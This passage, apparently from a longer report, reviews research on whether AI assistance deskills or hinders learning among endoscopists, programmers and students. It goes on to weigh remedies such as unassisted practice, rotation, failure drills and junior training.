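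Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
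|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, once adjusted for differences among the inexperienced group's patients.

This is reassuring, but it does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so the trial could have missed a loss almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of experience between the first and last phases, and because the trial had no comparison group, their normal improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

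Both results can be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. A temporary harm would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. They also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline. The Polish result is still a good reason to run a randomised trial, and *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as a signal that needs testing.

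### People who are still learning

The evidence about learners is stronger because researchers have randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

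The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, and was not significantly faster. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without.) The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is close to what a reviewer does. The median programmer ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it. Those without AI probably learned from fixing their errors.

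Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix problems repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
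| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who used AI but tried to understand the code learned about as much as those without AI. Those who asked the AI only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed it the whole task. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so the benefit seems to come from thinking about the code. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have just been more curious. The experiment also lasted only about an hour. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less of the user than a chat assistant does.

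*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a larger group. In its second experiment, 585 people worked on fraction problems with or without an AI, then all did three more without it. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems, and the others solved 77%. Within the AI group, those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% and those who asked for hints solved 76%, although here too, people had chosen how to use the AI.

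The AI group cannot have forgotten how to do fractions in a 15-minute session, but they had practised less and may also have been less willing to make an effort after losing the tool. In an earlier experiment, people who lost the AI skipped more problems, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

Most of the longer studies are of schoolchildren. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one by Strömberg and colleagues that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students took up AI, their homework marks rose and their scores in closed-book exams fell, and they later did worse in entrance exams. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so those who took it up may have differed from those who didn't in ways the analysis missed.

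AI can also teach. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI did better in later examinations than those who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, but the result is plausible because a mark on the screen immediately shows trainees what they overlooked. An agent that delivers a finished report doesn't give this feedback.

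Employers are unlikely to see from their usual records that someone isn't learning. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, data on AI use at work shows people using the abilities they have, but not whether they are forming new ones. A junior analyst who finishes twice as many reports with an agent looks like a fast learner. To find out whether the analyst is learning, the employer has to have them write a report without the agent.

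### Which remedies have support

Aviation has the longest record of practising skills that automation has taken over. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, and airlines regularly test pilots in simulators that can reproduce rare failures. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots' hand skills stayed largely intact but their skills in keeping track of the situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next faded. This suggests that practice should include those thinking skills as well as flying by hand.

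Flying by hand in good weather therefore mostly exercises the skills that are least at risk. Similarly, a lawyer who drafts one standard contract a month without AI practices drafting but gets little practice at noticing what is missing from an unusual one. Unassisted work should include difficult cases.

Working some cases without the agent adds a moderate amount of time. Suppose a case takes an analyst 20 minutes with an agent and 60 without. Doing one case in ten unassisted raises the time for ten cases from 200 minutes to 240. The World Economic Forum recommends that institutions require this practice, which seems wise because a busy analyst will otherwise skip it.

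Regular unassisted work may not be enough on its own to preserve these skills. In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after the clinics introduced it, far more than most employers would allow. If the AI did cause the fall in detection, that much unassisted work did not prevent it.

People who attempt each task before seeing the AI's output get practice on every case. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pools studies of lung scans and finds that reading the scan first and checking the AI's marks afterwards added about 78 seconds per case, which was not statistically significant. The paper argues that this order preserves radiologists' skills. That expectation is reasonable, but reading times can't confirm it.

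Making help slightly harder to get may also encourage people to try first. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was taken away. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback on people's own thinking led them to hand less work to an AI assistant.

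Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Rotation gives people longer stretches of practice than doing one case in ten unassisted, and the unassisted group can keep working if the agent fails.

Simulated failures give the most direct practice in diagnosis, and they can go further than seeded errors. The company could tell a team that the agent has corrupted a month of invoices, give them a copy of the records, and have them find the cause and finish the work by hand. Bainbridge warned against making the real system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Teams can't rehearse unforeseen failures, so drills should teach general methods of diagnosis as well as responses to known faults.

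Of these approaches, only AI designed to guide people has good support from experiments with AI, and only among learners. In a trial with high-school students by Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted AI help during maths practice lowered students' scores when they later worked without it, but a tutor designed to guide them largely prevented the loss. Support for regular unassisted work, rotation and drills comes from aviation and from reasoning about how people learn. No trial described here tests whether these methods preserve the skills of professionals who use AI.

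### Training juniors whose work agents now do

Junior staff used to learn by doing routine work, such as checking invoices or drafting simple contracts. If agents do all of it, a company saves money now but may run out of competent reviewers later. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* raises this concern about trainee sonographers, who may never learn to recognise when the AI is wrong if they always train with it. It acknowledges there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that field.

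If firms stop hiring juniors, the shortage of reviewers would appear only years later. Suppose a firm has ten reviewers, two leave each year, and a junior takes five years to become a good reviewer. The firm needs ten juniors in training at any time to replace the people who leave. If it stops hiring juniors today, it will still have ten reviewers in five years, because those already in training will fill the gaps. After that it will lose two a year. If it starts hiring juniors again a year into the shortage, its last reviewer will have left before the first of them is ready. It could recruit experienced people from other firms, but those firms may have stopped training juniors too.

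A training post should therefore keep some routine work as practice. A junior can do a case alone while the agent does the same case, so the customer doesn't have to wait. The junior then compares the two versions and explains the differences to a senior colleague, who says which is right and why. This is slower than having the junior approve the agent's work, and the firm should budget for it as training. The junior should also take regular tests without AI, because work produced with an agent is weak evidence of what they have learned.

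### Skills that people can let go

Nobody has time to practise everything an agent does. A skill is a good candidate to let go if people don't need it to judge the work and can reliably get the same result another way. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact syntax of code to matter less as AI spreads, since a quick search can correct a slip. They consider reading code, debugging it and understanding its main ideas more important for supervising AI. An accountant can stop adding columns by hand, but still needs to notice when a total is ten times too large.

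Tasks that look clerical can contain a check worth keeping. Deloitte's staff had AI complete their citations, but a person completing them by hand would often have looked up each book or article, and might have noticed if one did not exist. Before giving such a task to AI, a company should ask what problems people used to notice while doing it, and assign someone to check for them.

The time available for relearning matters too. If an agent breaks down, a team that has forgotten how to build a monthly sales chart can relearn it in a day, but a doctor cannot stop during an examination to relearn how to recognise an adenoma.

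A company can reasonably let most people lose a skill, including the skill of reviewing, if the agent does better alone than with a reviewer and the company has stopped checking every case. A few people still need to be able to do the work so they can audit a sample, judge whether a new version of the agent is worse, and take over if the agent fails. A manual will not replace them, because people remember little of what they are taught in a classroom and never practise, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators.
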